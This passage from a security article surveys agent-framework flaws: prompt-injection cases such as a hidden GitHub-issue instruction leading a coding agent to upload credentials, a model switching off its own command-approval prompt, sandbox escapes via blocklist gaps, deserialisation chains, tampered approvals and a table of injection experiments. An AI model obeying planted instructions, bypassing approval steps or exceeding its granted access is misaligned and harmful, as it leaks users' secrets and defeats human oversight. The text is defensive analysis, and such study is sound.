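Ingber and Ivgi distinguished CoreBreak from prompt injection, in which the model reads an attacker's text and makes the tool call itself. Wysopal gives an example of prompt injection from internal testing at the games company Roblox, where an instruction hidden in a GitHub issue led the coding agent Claude Code to upload credentials to a public repository. A more resistant model or a better input filter might have prevented that upload, but neither could prevent a tool call in which the model had no part, as in CoreBreak.

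The repairs for CoreBreak don't stop prompt injection either. In the experiment with the summarising agent, the planted text led the model to call the confidential-file tool. A relay like Vercel's would have found a real model turn with the same tool and arguments and allowed the call. A model's request doesn't prove that the user wanted the action, so the action needs its own authorisation check, preferably one enforced outside the agent's process.

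Two further flaws, both in Amazon's collection of ready-made tools for Strands, combine prompt injection with a missing decision by a person. One of these tools runs operating system commands and asks the operator to approve each one first. AWS's *CVE-2026-18733* (2026) explains that the model could turn off this approval request through a setting in the tool's arguments. An attacker's text could therefore lead the model to run commands without approval. Version 0.8.0 fixed the flaw.

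Three weeks after that bulletin, AWS's *CVE-2026-78379* (2026) disclosed a similar bypass in a tool that runs Python code. The attack required the agent to also have a tool that invokes several others in a single call. Since version 0.8.5, the Python tool has read the setting only from an environment variable that the operator controls.

In both cases the model took its turn, so a check for model mediation would not have caught the problem. The error was letting the model control whether its own action needed approval. ADK's failure to check whether confirmation was needed was related, because the framework also relied on data that an attacker could influence.

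### Exploitation and the traces it would leave

The researchers reported the flaws privately, and all three vendors fixed their products before the Black Hat talk. trackr.live found no public evidence of attacks, and the exploit marker in Google's score indicates only a proof of concept. However, Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-61722 · Npm · @Ai-Sdk/Harness-Opencode* states that real-world exploitation of the Codex flaw has been reported. NVD's record of the flaw contains no such report, so the claim needs corroboration.

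The lack of confirmed attacks is only moderately reassuring, because an attack of this kind can look like normal use. In most of these cases, the attack uses a tool the agent already has, with its usual permissions. The telling sign is a tool call that no earlier model turn authorised.

trackr.live recommends searching logs for that pattern and warns that the order of events matters. After a tool returns its result, the loop normally invokes the model again, so the log of an attack may still contain a model turn. A search that only asks whether one occurred would miss the attack. Gaps in the log cause the opposite error, since a legitimate call looks unauthorised if the logging system dropped the record of the model turn behind it.

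Wysopal argues that a system should be able to identify the event that authorised each sensitive tool call, along with the identity and arguments used to run it. If the dispatch layer requires that evidence before running the tool, it can block an unauthorised call and log the same evidence.

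## Model output run as code, and sandboxes that fail to contain it

A dispatch layer that requires such evidence would still run any tool call the model really made, even if its arguments were dangerous. Two flaws in Semantic Kernel, Microsoft's open-source framework for building agents, became public in February 2026, and Microsoft explained them in detail in May. In both, an ordinary tool call from a real model turn could give an attacker control of the computer running the agent. In one demonstration, a single prompt opened the computer's calculator, a harmless stand-in for any program the attacker might choose.

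### How an argument becomes an action

The dispatch layer passes a tool call's arguments to the function as data. Some functions treat them only as data, for example by comparing a city name with a database field. Others open the file at a given path, fetch a given web address, pass an argument to the operating system as a command, or run it as program code. In those cases, whoever chooses the argument controls part of what the computer does.

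Microsoft advises developers to treat any tool parameter the model can influence as attacker-controlled input, because a stranger's text may have affected the value the model writes. The risk exists even when only employees use the agent, since an employee can ask it to summarise an email from anyone. Declaring that a parameter must be text doesn't help, because hostile code is also text.

Microsoft compares the problem to SQL injection, a weakness in early web applications that inserted whatever a visitor typed into database commands. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) rejects that comparison for prompt injection, arguing in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* that nobody can fully prevent a model from being misled, whereas programmers can fix a classical flaw like SQL injection.

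The two positions are compatible because the Semantic Kernel attacks had two stages. Planted instructions first led the model to write a malicious function argument, and the framework then used that argument unsafely. NCSC's pessimism applies to the first stage. The second stage depended on a conventional software error with known fixes, so developers can protect the host even if the model still follows planted instructions.

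### A search filter evaluated as Python

CVE-2026-26030 was a flaw in Semantic Kernel's In-Memory Vector Store, which keeps records in the program's memory and searches them by similarity of meaning. To demonstrate it, Microsoft's researchers built an agent that finds hotels. When a user asks for hotels in Paris, the model calls the search tool with "Paris" as the city. The tool filters out hotels in other cities and ranks the rest by similarity.

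Semantic Kernel discarded the other cities by inserting the city name into a short Python expression and passing it to `eval`, a Python function that runs text as code. It didn't sanitise the name first, so a value containing Python syntax could become part of the program. The attack required a way to influence the agent's input and a search tool that used this store with its default settings, so an agent could be vulnerable even if its developer had made no mistake.

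Semantic Kernel's developers had anticipated the danger and added three protections. The filter had to be a single expression of a permitted type, which ruled out import statements and class definitions. A validator rejected any expression containing a name on a blocklist. The expression then ran without Python's usual built-in functions.

Microsoft's researchers got past all three. Their expression had the permitted outer form, and its harmful operations used names that were not on the list. Removing the built-in functions did not stop it, because the expression reached equivalent functions through objects that Python always provides.

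This kind of failure is hard to avoid in a dynamic language such as Python, where a running program can inspect its own objects and follow references from a simple value to other parts of the program. Code can often reach an operation without using the name that a blocklist bans. The blocklist fails if its author misses even one such route, including any that a new library adds. Tests offer limited reassurance because they mostly cover attacks the author already knows.

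An allowlist starts instead from what the feature needs. A search filter has to compare fields with values and combine the results, which requires only a small part of Python. The repair in version 1.39.4 has four layers:

| Part of the expression | What the repaired filter accepts |
|---|---|
| Syntax | Comparisons, Boolean logic, arithmetic, fixed values and similar safe constructs |
| Function calls | Only functions on a list of safe ones |
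| Attributes | Any except those on a list of dangerous names |
| Standalone names | Only the name that stands for the record under test |

A filter for hotels in Paris below a certain price still works. An expression that needs anything outside the permitted set fails, even if nobody anticipated the attack. The rule for attributes is still a blocklist, but it is no longer the only defense. A legitimate filter may also fail because it uses a function nobody listed. Saltzer and Schroeder preferred that kind of mistake because people notice it.

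The repair keeps the filter as a Python expression but restricts what it can contain. A stricter design would pass the city name to a fixed comparison function instead of building code from it, though this would make filters less flexible. Allowlists can also fail if an approved item is too powerful. According to Cyber Security News (2026), Google's automation for ADK's code repository restricted an agent to two approved programs, but one of them could run other commands.

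The public records don't fully describe the Semantic Kernel flaw. GitHub's *Microsoft Semantic Kernel InMemoryVectorStore filter functionality vulnerable to remote code execution* (2026), published on 19 February, links to a change that blocks dangerous attribute names. From that description, the fix seems to be little more than a longer blocklist.

The description of who could attack is a bigger problem. Microsoft's *GitHub* (2026), the flaw's March entry in the company's security update guide, describes an attacker who reaches an application that lets users submit filter strings. The hotel agent's users instead write ordinary requests, and the framework builds the filter. A developer who read only the March entry could reasonably have concluded that a chat agent was safe. The entry also contradicts itself on whether the attacker needs an account. It gives a score of 9.9 but rates exploitation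 as unlikely and lists no known attacks.

### A host function exposed by mistake

Semantic Kernel also has a plugin that runs Python code in a cloud sandbox with its own file system. The plugin's functions for uploading and downloading files run on the host, outside the sandbox.

In the .NET version of Semantic Kernel, someone had accidentally labelled the download function as a tool (CVE-2026-25592). The label exposed the function to the model, along with a parameter for where on the host to save the file, and the function accepted any path. An attacker who could influence the model could have it create a program in the sandbox and save that program on the host, in a place where the operating system would later start it.

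The sandbox kept the code inside it from reaching the host, but the agent also had a download function that ran outside the sandbox. In Anderson's terms, that function was a route around the monitor. Vercel's relay had a similar weakness at the same boundary, although the model was meant to use the host's tools in Vercel's design but not in Semantic Kernel's.

An injected instruction could also copy keys or credentials from the host into the sandbox, because the upload function in both the Python and .NET versions accepted any host path.

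The main fix removed the label from the download function, so the model can no longer call it. When developers call the function from their own code, Semantic Kernel now checks that the requested path falls within a permitted directory. It resolves the path to its full form first, because a path can appear to point to one folder but lead to another. Microsoft describes the similar protections for uploads as opt-in, so upgrading may not be enough to protect an application that uploads files.

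For developers who could not upgrade, GitHub's *Semantic Kernel has Arbitrary File Write via AI Agent Function Calling* (2026) recommends a tool guardrail that they have to write themselves, a filter that checks the path in every upload or download call against an allowlist.

The advisory's text describes a file-writing flaw in the .NET version, fixed in 1.71.0, but its machine-readable data also lists Python versions before 1.39.3 as affected. The upload problem may explain the difference. Teams using the Python version should rely on the machine-readable data rather than the advisory's title.

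MITRE's official record, *CVE-2026-25592* (2026), includes a 9 February assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA that found no exploitation. The flaw had become public only three days earlier, so the assessment is weak evidence about whether anyone exploited it later.

### When the sandbox is unavailable

An agent can also lose its sandbox without any attack. CrewAI's code interpreter tool was meant to run model-written Python in a container managed by Docker, a common program for isolating software. Whenever Docker was unavailable, the tool ran the code in a restricted Python environment instead, according to its documentation, *CodeInterpreterTool*.

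That environment relied on another blocklist. CERT Coordination Center's *CrewAI contains multiple vulnerabilities including SSRF, RCE and local file read* (2026) reports that the list omitted a module that lets Python call C functions, so code could escape the environment (CVE-2026-2275). The note, published on 30 March, also reports that CrewAI did not properly check that Docker was still running (CVE-2026-2287). Two other flaws were in tools that fetched web addresses or read local files without validating them. An attacker who could influence an agent that had the code tool, directly or through a planted document, could combine all four flaws.

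CrewAI disputed part of this, replying that the tool checked for Docker before each execution and that the documentation described the fallback. If so, another check would have achieved little, because the problem was how the tool responded when Docker was unavailable.

A control fails open if the action goes ahead when the control is unavailable, and fails closed if the action is blocked. When Docker was unavailable, CrewAI's tool ran code in a weaker restricted environment, which amounted to failing open for any code that could escape it. If the tool had failed closed, it would have returned an error, and the agent could not have run code until someone restored Docker.

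Developers write fallbacks to keep software running when a component is unavailable. Switching to a slower server when the main one is down is usually sensible because the user gets the same result. Switching from a container to restricted Python can also give the same result, so the loss of isolation is easy to miss. A developer might test an agent on a laptop with Docker, then deploy it to a server without Docker, and it would appear to work equally well on both.

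CrewAI acknowledged that a "silent fallback" could leave users with less isolation than they expected. According to its documentation, the tool wrote the chosen method to its output, so a careful operator could have noticed the fallback, but this message did not stop the code from running.

CrewAI's documentation described the Docker mode as safe regardless of what the code contained, but warned further down that the container could access the application's working directory. Model-written code could therefore reach any sensitive file there.

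The severity scores are high, but the estimated likelihood of attack is low. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-2287* (2026), a record from Spain's cybersecurity institute, lists a score of 9.8 for the missing Docker check. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-2275* (2026) lists 9.6 for the escape and an estimated probability of exploitation below 1%. That estimate covers attacks on the internet in general, not the risk to a particular agent that runs code for strangers.

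CrewAI first planned to add the missing module and related ones to the blocklist, and was considering an option to fail closed. Its changelog lists a fix for a sandbox escape in a pre-release of 15 March, but two weeks later the CERT Coordination Center still reported no complete patch. According to CrewAI's release notes, version 1.14.0 then removed the tool and added checks on file paths and web addresses. By 20 May, CrewAI said that its current releases fixed all four flaws.

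CrewAI now refers developers to separate sandbox services. This removes the faulty fallback, but each developer must decide what happens when the sandbox service does not respond. If the developer's code runs the program locally in that case, the same problem returns.

*30 Days of Agent CVEs* (Callahan, 2026) reports that PraisonAI, another agent framework, ran model-written code without validating it or using a sandbox. The flaw received a score of 10.0.

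Sandboxes that are off by default leave a similar gap. In August 2026, Google advised developers to run all generated code inside gVisor, a sandbox that sits between a program and the operating system's kernel, with no network access and strict resource limits. That month, Google Cloud added a sandbox to CodeMender, a command-line coding agent, but left it off by default so that the agent could fetch dependencies without interruption. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*, a later release turned it on by default. Users can still turn it off.

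### The same blocklist problem in Google's ADK

In September 2026, Google disclosed a blocklist failure in adk web, the browser interface for developing and testing agents in its ADK framework. Google Cloud's *Remote Code Execution in Google ADK for Python* (2026) describes how a remote attacker without an account could run arbitrary code by having the interface replay a crafted test session. The flaw, CVE-2026-79696, affected versions 2.0.0 to 2.6.0 where the testing library pytest was installed. Google Cloud gives it the maximum severity score of 10 and classifies it as an incomplete list of disallowed inputs.

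The hostile input came from a remote user, so a better-behaved model would not have helped. The pytest condition also suggests that whether a blocklist works can depend on which packages are installed on the computer. This list covered Python's standard library, but developers install many other packages, and any of them may offer another way to perform a forbidden operation.

Version 2.7.0 fixes the flaw, and Google Cloud also advises against exposing `adk web` to a network. Security vendor HOL Guard's tracking page, *CVE 2026 79696 remote code execution in google adk for python*, did not list the flaw as exploited when the vendor checked its sources on 24 October.

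Earlier that year, in April, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-4810* (2026) recorded a related flaw that let attackers run code on an ADK server without logging in. ADK's developers responded in part by blocking a field in agent configuration files. Aikido's *google-adk is vulnerable to Remote Code Execution (RCE)* (2026) then reported that nested configurations could bypass validation. Version 1.31.1 fixed this problem.

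In the same month, TristanInSec (2026) proposed in *fix* that ADK also reject uploaded configurations that refer to Python code outside its built-in tools and agent classes. A maintainer replied that the problem arose only with the field ADK now blocked, and that the web interface was a developer tool not meant for production. TristanInSec answered that blocking the field left another route open.

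In May, another proposed change, *security* (Ashutosh0x, 2026), offered a blocklist of Python modules that configuration files could not load. The blocklist grew from 28 to 36 entries during review. ADK's automated reviewer noted that an allowlist would be more secure but recommended the blocklist because an allowlist would break developers' custom packages. The proposal was still open in early June, and Google Cloud's September record does not connect it with the list that failed.

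The reviewer's concern about custom packages is the best argument for a blocklist. A framework exists partly to run code its authors have never seen, so they cannot list every safe module in advance. But each developer knows which packages their agent uses and could add them to an allowlist. That would slow setup, and some developers would probably approve too much, but forgetting to list a package would cause an error instead of a vulnerability.

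An agent can bring an attacker's content onto the developer's computer, which weakens the maintainer's argument that the interface is only a developer tool. Microsoft (2026) demonstrated this with AutoGen Studio, a prototyping interface for AutoGen. A web page that an agent opened in its browser could connect to AutoGen Studio on the same computer and make it start any program. The interface trusted local connections, skipped authentication for this service and let the request specify which program to run.

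Microsoft fixed the problem before the affected code reached PyPI, so the problem exposed only developers who built AutoGen Studio from its main branch during a limited period. AutoGen Studio now stores the program's settings on the server and authenticates the requests that set them. Microsoft also advises developers to allow only approved programs and to run a browsing agent under an identity separate from their own.

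### What model-side defences can contribute

Microsoft concludes from the Semantic Kernel flaws that "your LLM is not a security boundary". A security boundary has to hold however an attacker words a request, and its owner should know in advance what it will block. Refusal training and a firm system prompt make harmful tool calls less likely but do not rule them out.

NCSC reaches a similar conclusion, calling a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". Hardy's remedy for his compiler has no equivalent for language models, because they do not inherently distinguish instructions from data. According to The Record, NCSC applies this criticism both to detecting injected prompts and to training models to separate instructions from data. NCSC advises developers to reduce the likelihood and impact of an attack, and to reconsider using a model if they cannot accept the remaining risk.

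A low failure rate may not be enough when an attacker can try repeatedly. Suppose a model resists 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent. The chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Real attempts are not independent, and an operator may notice and block an attacker long before the hundredth. Even so, a 99% resistance rate that would be excellent in a benchmark would be poor protection for a server. An allowlist in the dispatch layer, by contrast, accepts or rejects a given expression the same way every time.

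Model-side defences are still useful because the allowlist solves only part of the problem. It can check that an argument is a city name, but not that the user wanted to search that city. If a planted review leads the agent to recommend a particular hotel, every argument may be valid. Fixed rules can check some such actions, as with the refund account in the shop example, but a recommendation has no correct value to check against, so the model's resistance to planted text matters more there.

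In the AutoGen Studio case, a filter around the model, such as Microsoft's Prompt Shields, could also provide an early warning by detecting planted text that steers the agent to a malicious page. It could not intercept the page's own script, which ran in the browser without the model making another decision. If the user had entered the page's address, there might have been no injected instruction to detect.

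Microsoft therefore recommends combining warnings from the model's filters with host monitoring. A suspicious prompt followed by the agent's process opening a command shell is much stronger evidence of an attack than the prompt alone. For the search-filter flaw, Microsoft advises teams to check the whole period in which they ran a vulnerable version for unexpected programs, network connections and files that would restart an attacker's code. A team that finds any should treat the computer as compromised and replace the credentials the agent could access.

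The search queries that Microsoft published for this purpose need adjusting. They cover only the previous 30 days, but GitHub announced the fix in February, so a team that upgraded promptly and ran them unchanged in May would have searched only the period after its upgrade. The queries also look for processes whose command line (or, in one query, folder path) contains terms such as "semantic kernel", so they could miss an agent running under an unrelated name.

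## Saved state and configuration that the framework trusts

In the Semantic Kernel flaws, a dangerous value went straight from the model's tool call into the host program. Such a value can also cause harm later, after a framework has saved it and read it back.

Agents save message history so a model can continue a conversation, caches to avoid repeating a model turn, and checkpoints so a framework can recover from a crash. *ACRFence* (2026), a paper on restoring agents, describes how operators also use checkpoints to rewind an agent and try another approach. Approval steps also need checkpoints. According to LangChain's *Interrupts*, LangGraph can pause for a person only if the developer has set up a checkpointer, which writes the agent's state to storage.

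The saved data mixes users' messages, model replies and text from web pages. A developer might treat a web page as untrusted when it arrives, but the same text later comes back from the application's own database, often with nothing to show its origin. The survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026) warns that poisoned records can resurface this way as trusted context for the model. In the flaws below, the framework's own code trusted the records, so a more cautious model could not have made them safe to load.

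Deserialisation turns stored text or bytes back into the objects a running program works with, such as a message or a prompt template. This is riskier than reading a plain value because creating an object can run code, for example to open a file or a network connection. Whoever controls the stored data may therefore influence what the program does.

### A marker that ordinary data could imitate

In December 2025, LangChain disclosed a deserialisation flaw (CVE-2025-68664) in langchain-core, the package its other libraries build on. LangChain saves much of its data as dictionaries, which are sets of named fields. Some hold plain data, such as details of a model's reply. Others represent objects that LangChain should rebuild on loading, and it marks these with a reserved field called `lc`.

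The scheme is safe only if the loader can distinguish a genuine marker from plain data that contains the same field. Software usually ensures this by escaping such data, which here means wrapping it so that the loader treats it as plain data. LangChain's two saving functions omitted that step, according to GitHub's *LangChain serialization injection vulnerability enables secret extraction in dumps/loads APIs* (2025). If a user's data contained the reserved field, LangChain saved it unchanged and later rebuilt it as a LangChain object. Microsoft calls this a classic injection flaw, in which software fails to separate data from control signals.

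The marker could reach storage through prompt injection. GitHub says the most common route is extra fields in the model's response. Some LangChain features save and reload those fields automatically while streaming output, so an application could be vulnerable even if its developer never called the loading function. GitHub lists 12 affected uses, including message history and caches. Two of these process recorded runs, one for evaluation, so a reviewer could in principle trigger the flaw by examining the record of an attack.

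The most serious documented effect was the theft of secrets. Developers often keep API keys in environment variables, which are settings that the operating system passes to a program. LangChain's format lets a saved object refer to a variable by name instead of storing the key itself, and by default the loader filled in the value. An attacker who planted such a reference could therefore obtain the secret if the application showed them the loaded data.

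Cyata (2025), the security company whose researcher reported the flaw, found that an attacker could steal a secret without seeing the output. The loader only created objects from an allowlist of classes from LangChain and its partners. Most were harmless to create, but at least one made a network request when created, and that request could carry a secret to an attacker's server.

Sources disagree about whether the flaw also allowed code execution. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-68664* describes arbitrary code execution, but Cyata did not confirm a direct route to it. An attacker could make LangChain rebuild a prompt template in Jinja2, a format that can contain code, but the application would still have to render the template. Cyata's narrower account is better supported, because Red Hat itself rated the effect on integrity as low and on availability as none, which is inconsistent with arbitrary code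 execution. Red Hat scored the flaw 9.3 and NVD scored it 8.2, differing only on whether the effects extend beyond the vulnerable component.

Versions 1.2.5 and 0.3.81 escape the marker when saving. By default, LangChain's loader now also blocks Jinja2 templates, rebuilds only classes on a shorter allowlist, and no longer reads secrets from the environment. Developers can reverse each default for data they trust.

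The new loader defaults matter even though the original mistake was in the saving functions, because escaping protects only data that LangChain saves after the upgrade. A cache or message history from an older version may still contain a planted marker. The new defaults limit what that marker can do, unless a developer restores the old settings to keep an application working.

Cyata says the flaw went unnoticed for two and a half years, partly because people auditing deserialisation look at the loading code. LangChain's loader worked as intended, and the fault was a missing step elsewhere. Cyata reported the flaw on 4 December, and LangChain released a fix within three weeks. LangChain's JavaScript version had a closely related flaw.

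### How a search filter led to code execution

Yarden Porat, who reported the LangChain flaw, also examined how LangGraph stores checkpoints. *From SQLi to RCE* (Porat, 2026), published in June by the security company Check Point, describes three flaws. An attacker can combine two of them to run code on the server.

| Flaw | Affected package | Effect by itself | CVSS score | Patched version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
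| CVE-2025-67644 | SQLite checkpointer for Python | An attacker can change a database query | 7.3 | 3.0.1, December 2025 |
| CVE-2026-28277 | LangGraph for Python | Loading a checkpoint that an attacker wrote can run code | 6.8 | 1.0.10, March 2026 |
| CVE-2026-27022 | Redis checkpointer for JavaScript | An attacker can read other users' conversations | 6.5 | 1.0.2, February 2026 |

The attack starts with a search of an agent's earlier checkpoints, which LangGraph lets an application filter by details such as the step number. Each filter has a field name and a value. With SQLite, a small database often used for local storage, LangGraph passed the value separately from the query, the standard protection against SQL injection. But it inserted the field name directly into the query's text, as GitHub's *LangGraph's SQLite is vulnerable to SQL injection via metadata filter key* (2025) explains,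 so an attacker who could choose the field name could rewrite part of the query.

That was enough to make the database return a checkpoint that had never been stored there. LangGraph deserialised it like any other result. The loader accepted a binary format in which the data could name any Python function for LangGraph to call. An attacker could therefore run code by using the first flaw to supply data that exploited the second.

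Little in the individual records indicated that the flaws could be combined this way. GitHub's *LangGraph checkpoint loading has unsafe msgpack deserialization* (2026) describes the second flaw as a "post-exploitation" issue because an attacker would need to change checkpoints in storage, and the flaw's score is based on an attacker with high privileges. Porat's attack needed no such access, since the invented checkpoint existed only in the query's results. The first flaw's score is based on an attacker with local access to the computer, although GitHub's example of a vulnerable application is a web server. A team that prioritized patches by score alone would have treated neither flaw as critical.

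GitHub's March advisory added that LangGraph's developers knew of no practical way to exploit the loading flaw in existing deployments. Porat had reported all three flaws to them in November, but the December patch for SQLite had already broken the chain. The statement was therefore reasonable only for servers that had installed that patch.

An application was exposed to the full attack only if it ran unpatched versions with the SQLite checkpointer on the developer's own server and let users search the checkpoint history with field names they chose. LangGraph's download count of about 50 million a month is therefore weak evidence of how many servers were vulnerable. Check Point notes that self-hosted LangGraph has no built-in authentication, so a developer who put such a search on the internet without adding a login would have exposed it to anyone.

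GitHub argues that the SQL injection might give users no new privileges, because those allowed to choose field names probably have legitimate access to the checkpoint database already. That is plausible for an administrator's search page, but much less persuasive once the second flaw lets anyone with permission to search the database run code on the server.

LangChain's managed service, LangSmith Deployment, was not vulnerable to this attack. It stores checkpoints in PostgreSQL and does not let customers substitute their own checkpointer, so they could not reach the faulty SQLite code. Porat did find similar mistakes in the PostgreSQL checkpointer, which in some places inserted supposedly numeric values directly into queries, and worked with LangChain to correct them as a precaution.

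The Redis flaw has a narrower documented effect. Check Point lists Redis users among those exposed to the attack, but Porat traces code execution only through SQLite. GitHub's *RediSearch Query Injection in @langchain/langgraph-checkpoint-redis* (2026) describes an attacker who reads other users' saved conversations by changing the search. That loss of confidentiality is serious for a service with many customers, but it is not code execution. The public records also do not support a Redis version of the same chain, because the affected Redis package is written for JavaScript and the loading flaw is recorded only for Python.

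### A restriction that developers have to turn on

LangGraph 1.0.10 introduced an allowlist for loading checkpoints but left strict enforcement off by default. LangChain's *allowed_msgpack_modules* confirms that, in this mode, LangGraph still rebuilds types that are not on the list and logs a warning. LangChain's reference documentation still warns that someone who can write directly to the checkpoint database may be able to run code. A developer who upgrades without enabling strict mode therefore has little protection against a tampered database, although Check Point calls the flaw resolved in 1.0.10.

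The default is lenient for compatibility. A developer at the automation company UiPath explains in *[Feature Request] Wire allowed_msgpack_modules in langgraph.json* that its approval pauses place custom objects in the checkpoint. Under strict loading, objects whose types aren't on the allowlist come back as plain dictionaries, which can break code that expects the original objects, so an approval step could fail on resuming. LangGraph can reduce this problem by building an allowlist from the types a developer has declared, but some custom checkpointers don't support this. With those, LangGraph may skip enforcement and log a warning, even with strict mode on.

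The default may change. *How to register type in langgraph*, a post by sog on LangChain's forum, quotes a warning that a future version will block unregistered types. Until then, developers who want the protection have to enable strict mode and test that saved runs still resume.

The same loader has needed repeated repairs. In November 2025, GitHub's *LangGraph Checkpoint affected by RCE in "json" mode of JsonPlusSerializer* (2025) disclosed a code-execution flaw in how it handled JSON. In July 2026, PyPA's *LangGraph Checkpoint* (2026) recorded another flaw in JSON loading that could also let someone with write access to the store run code. This flaw affected the default loader for both SQLite and PostgreSQL. Version 4.1.1 of the checkpoint package removed the unsafe ways of rebuilding objects, but some checkpoints from before October 2025 no longer load as their original types.

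Loading a saved configuration can be dangerous even when it doesn't rebuild any objects. LangChain had old functions for loading a prompt from a configuration, which could name other files to include. The functions did not check where those files were, according to GitLab's *CVE-2026-34070* (2026). If an application accepted configurations from users, an attacker could read files elsewhere on the server, but only text, JSON or YAML files. Developers often keep credentials in JSON and YAML.

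LangChain fixed this flaw, which has a score of 7.5, in version 1.2.22. The functions now reject absolute paths and paths that lead outside the current folder unless the developer sets an option for trusted input, according to Corgea's *LangChain Core has Path Traversal vulnerabilites in legacy `load_prompt` functions*. LangChain plans to remove the functions in version 2.0.0.

### What tampering could do to approvals and evidence

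Documented effects of these flaws include secret theft, code execution and access to other users' conversations. The consequences for safety controls are mostly inferred from how the software works. For example, code running inside the agent's process could call a tool's function directly, bypassing any guardrail or approval step in the dispatch layer. A permission enforced by a separate system, such as a bank's limit on transfers, would still apply.

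An attacker might not need to run code. In a basic example from LangChain's documentation, an approval step shows a person the details of an action from the agent's saved state. The person answers only yes or no, and LangGraph uses an identifier to match the answer to the paused run. Suppose a manager at the shop sees a $40 refund, but while the run is paused, an attacker with write access changes the saved amount to $4,000. The manager then approves the refund. If the refund tool takes the amount from the reloaded state, it would pay $4,000 with a genuine approval. No public advisory for LangGraph reports such an attack, but the forged confirmations in ADK's session history show that altered state can defeat an approval step.

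Strict loading would not catch this change, because an allowlist of types checks only the type of each object, and 40 and 4,000 are both numbers. To detect the substitution, the application would have to keep a protected copy or signature of what the manager saw and check the call against it just before the tool runs. The signing key would have to be stored where an attacker with access to the checkpoint store could not reach it.

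Someone who can edit the store could also falsify the record of what the agent did. The SQLite attack could leave even less evidence, because its invented checkpoint was never in the database. An investigator who examined only the saved checkpoints might see nothing wrong, and would need the web server's request logs or a record of the programs the server started. Both risks are reasons to keep a separate, tamper-evident log.

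GitHub and PyPA advise developers to treat checkpoint stores as "integrity-sensitive", restrict who can write to them and replace credentials after suspected tampering. Neither had evidence of attacks through the loading flaws they describe. Because the store contains private conversations, some teams might protect it only against reading, and they would miss the threat to approvals.

Restoring a checkpoint can also make an agent repeat an action, even when nobody has altered the checkpoint. In an example from *ACRFence*, a user asks an agent to send $500 to Bob. The agent makes the transfer and then contacts a receipt service that Bob controls, which returns a malformed response that crashes the agent. The framework restores the checkpoint from before the transfer, and the agent sends the money again. The model generates a new reference number for the second transfer, so the bank accepts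 it as a separate payment and Bob receives $1,000.

The saved state was accurate when the framework wrote it, but restoring it did not undo the payment at the bank. *ACRFence* surveyed 12 major agent frameworks and found none that ensured a tool's external effects happen exactly once. If a person had approved the transfer before the checkpoint, that one approval could cover both payments. A developer can prevent the duplicate by having ordinary code generate the reference number and save it before the transfer, if the bank rejects a second payment with the same number.

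## Permissions lost between tools and between agents

Restoring a checkpoint can let one approval authorise two payments. A restriction can also disappear during an ordinary run, when one component's output becomes the next component's instruction. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, which requires only permission to read. One message contains a stranger's request for a payment, and the agent passes the request to a finance agent without the read-only limit. The finance agent has valid credentials, so the payment goes through. The payment service can confirm which agent is calling, but it cannot detect that a stranger's email prompted the call.

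Developers often divide work between agents to prevent this, so that the agent reading the email cannot pay anyone. But an agent's role only determines which tools it has, while authorisation for a particular request depends on who made it and what they were allowed to ask for. In the invoice example, each agent kept to its role, because the reading agent asked another agent to make the payment instead of using the payment tool itself.

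*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes this form of the confused deputy problem, in which the deputy's role is split between programs, as a prominent authorisation failure in systems with several agents. Language models are especially prone to it because their training generally doesn't teach them to question the authority behind an instruction.

### Twelve attacks on four frameworks

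The injection tests on the summarising agent were two of twelve experiments that Lazer and colleagues published in November 2026. All twelve used the same four frameworks and gpt-4o-mini, and the researchers kept the attacks and tools as similar as the frameworks allowed. An attack counted as successful only if the unauthorised action took place, such as opening a protected file.

| Group | Attack | Result | What decided it |
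|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Direct and indirect (two experiments) | One wording in four worked, in every framework except AutoGen | The model's choice of tool |
| Resource access | Chaining tools to reach a secret | Succeeded in all four | The model's choice of tools, with no check against the task |
| Resource access | Redirecting a file link after the check | Succeeded in all four | The timing of the check |
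| Resource access | A path leading out of the permitted folder | Blocked in all four | A path check or sandbox |
| Command execution | Injected shell commands | Blocked in all four | An approval step in LangChain, the model elsewhere |
| Command execution | An encoded instruction passed to a privileged agent | Succeeded in three, partly in LangChain | The model, with no check at the handoff |
| Command execution | A remote-control command passed to a privileged agent | Blocked in all four | A pattern detector at the shell |
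| Memory | False claims in the conversation | Repeated in 66.9% to 92.8% of cases | Mostly the model |
| Memory | False records in long-term memory | Repeated in 45.1% to 49.3% of cases | The search index and the model |
| Trust between agents | Forged delegation | Succeeded in every unprotected set-up and no protected one | A check at the handoff |
| Trust between agents | Forged identity | Succeeded in every unprotected set-up and no protected one | A check before execution |

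In the tool-chaining experiment, the agent's task was to summarise a deployment report, but it also had tools for reading, encoding and writing files. It received an injected instruction to read a secret, encode it and write it to a report. Agents in all four frameworks read the secret, though they differed in how many of the remaining steps they completed. Each tool had harmless uses, but no code compared the sequence of calls with the user's task.

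The stale file check, by contrast, failed because its result was out of date in all three frameworks by the time an agent read the file. The agent opened a report through a symbolic link, a file-system entry that points to another file, and the researchers redirected the link to a private file after the check. LangChain kept the result of the check in the tool's data, and LangGraph kept it in the workflow's shared state. In AutoGen, one agent checked the path and passed the result to another agent, which read the file.

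Path containment gave the best result. A list of attachments included a path that led out of the agent's folder to customer credentials. Code in the LangChain, LangGraph and AutoGen set-ups resolved each path to its full form and rejected any outside the folder, while OpenClaw relied on its sandbox. All four still processed the legitimate attachments. This is evidence that containment works, but Lazer and colleagues report the result only for protected set-ups, so it does not show that the frameworks provide containment by default.

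Two of the command experiments directly tested agents with separate roles. In one, the first agent could decode text but had no access to files or commands, and its output went automatically to a second agent that could create files. In three frameworks, the second agent created the file requested in the encoded instruction. In LangChain, it also called the tool, but a decoding error changed the file name. Withholding tools from the first agent did not block the instruction, because the second agent received it and had the tools to act on it.

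In the other, a planner that could only read maintenance requests wrote instructions for an executor with a simulated shell. One request produced an ordinary remote-login command, which ran. A second produced a command that would have given an outsider control of the computer, but a detector at the shell recognised that type of command and blocked it. Nothing had established that the planner was allowed to order either command.

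The injected shell commands would have listed and then deleted a directory. Only LangChain's agent adopted them, and its approval step stopped the run before they reached the computer. The other three agents ignored the instruction. LangChain's result is arguably more reassuring, because its control worked after the model had failed, while the other three runs never tested a control.

### False information in memory

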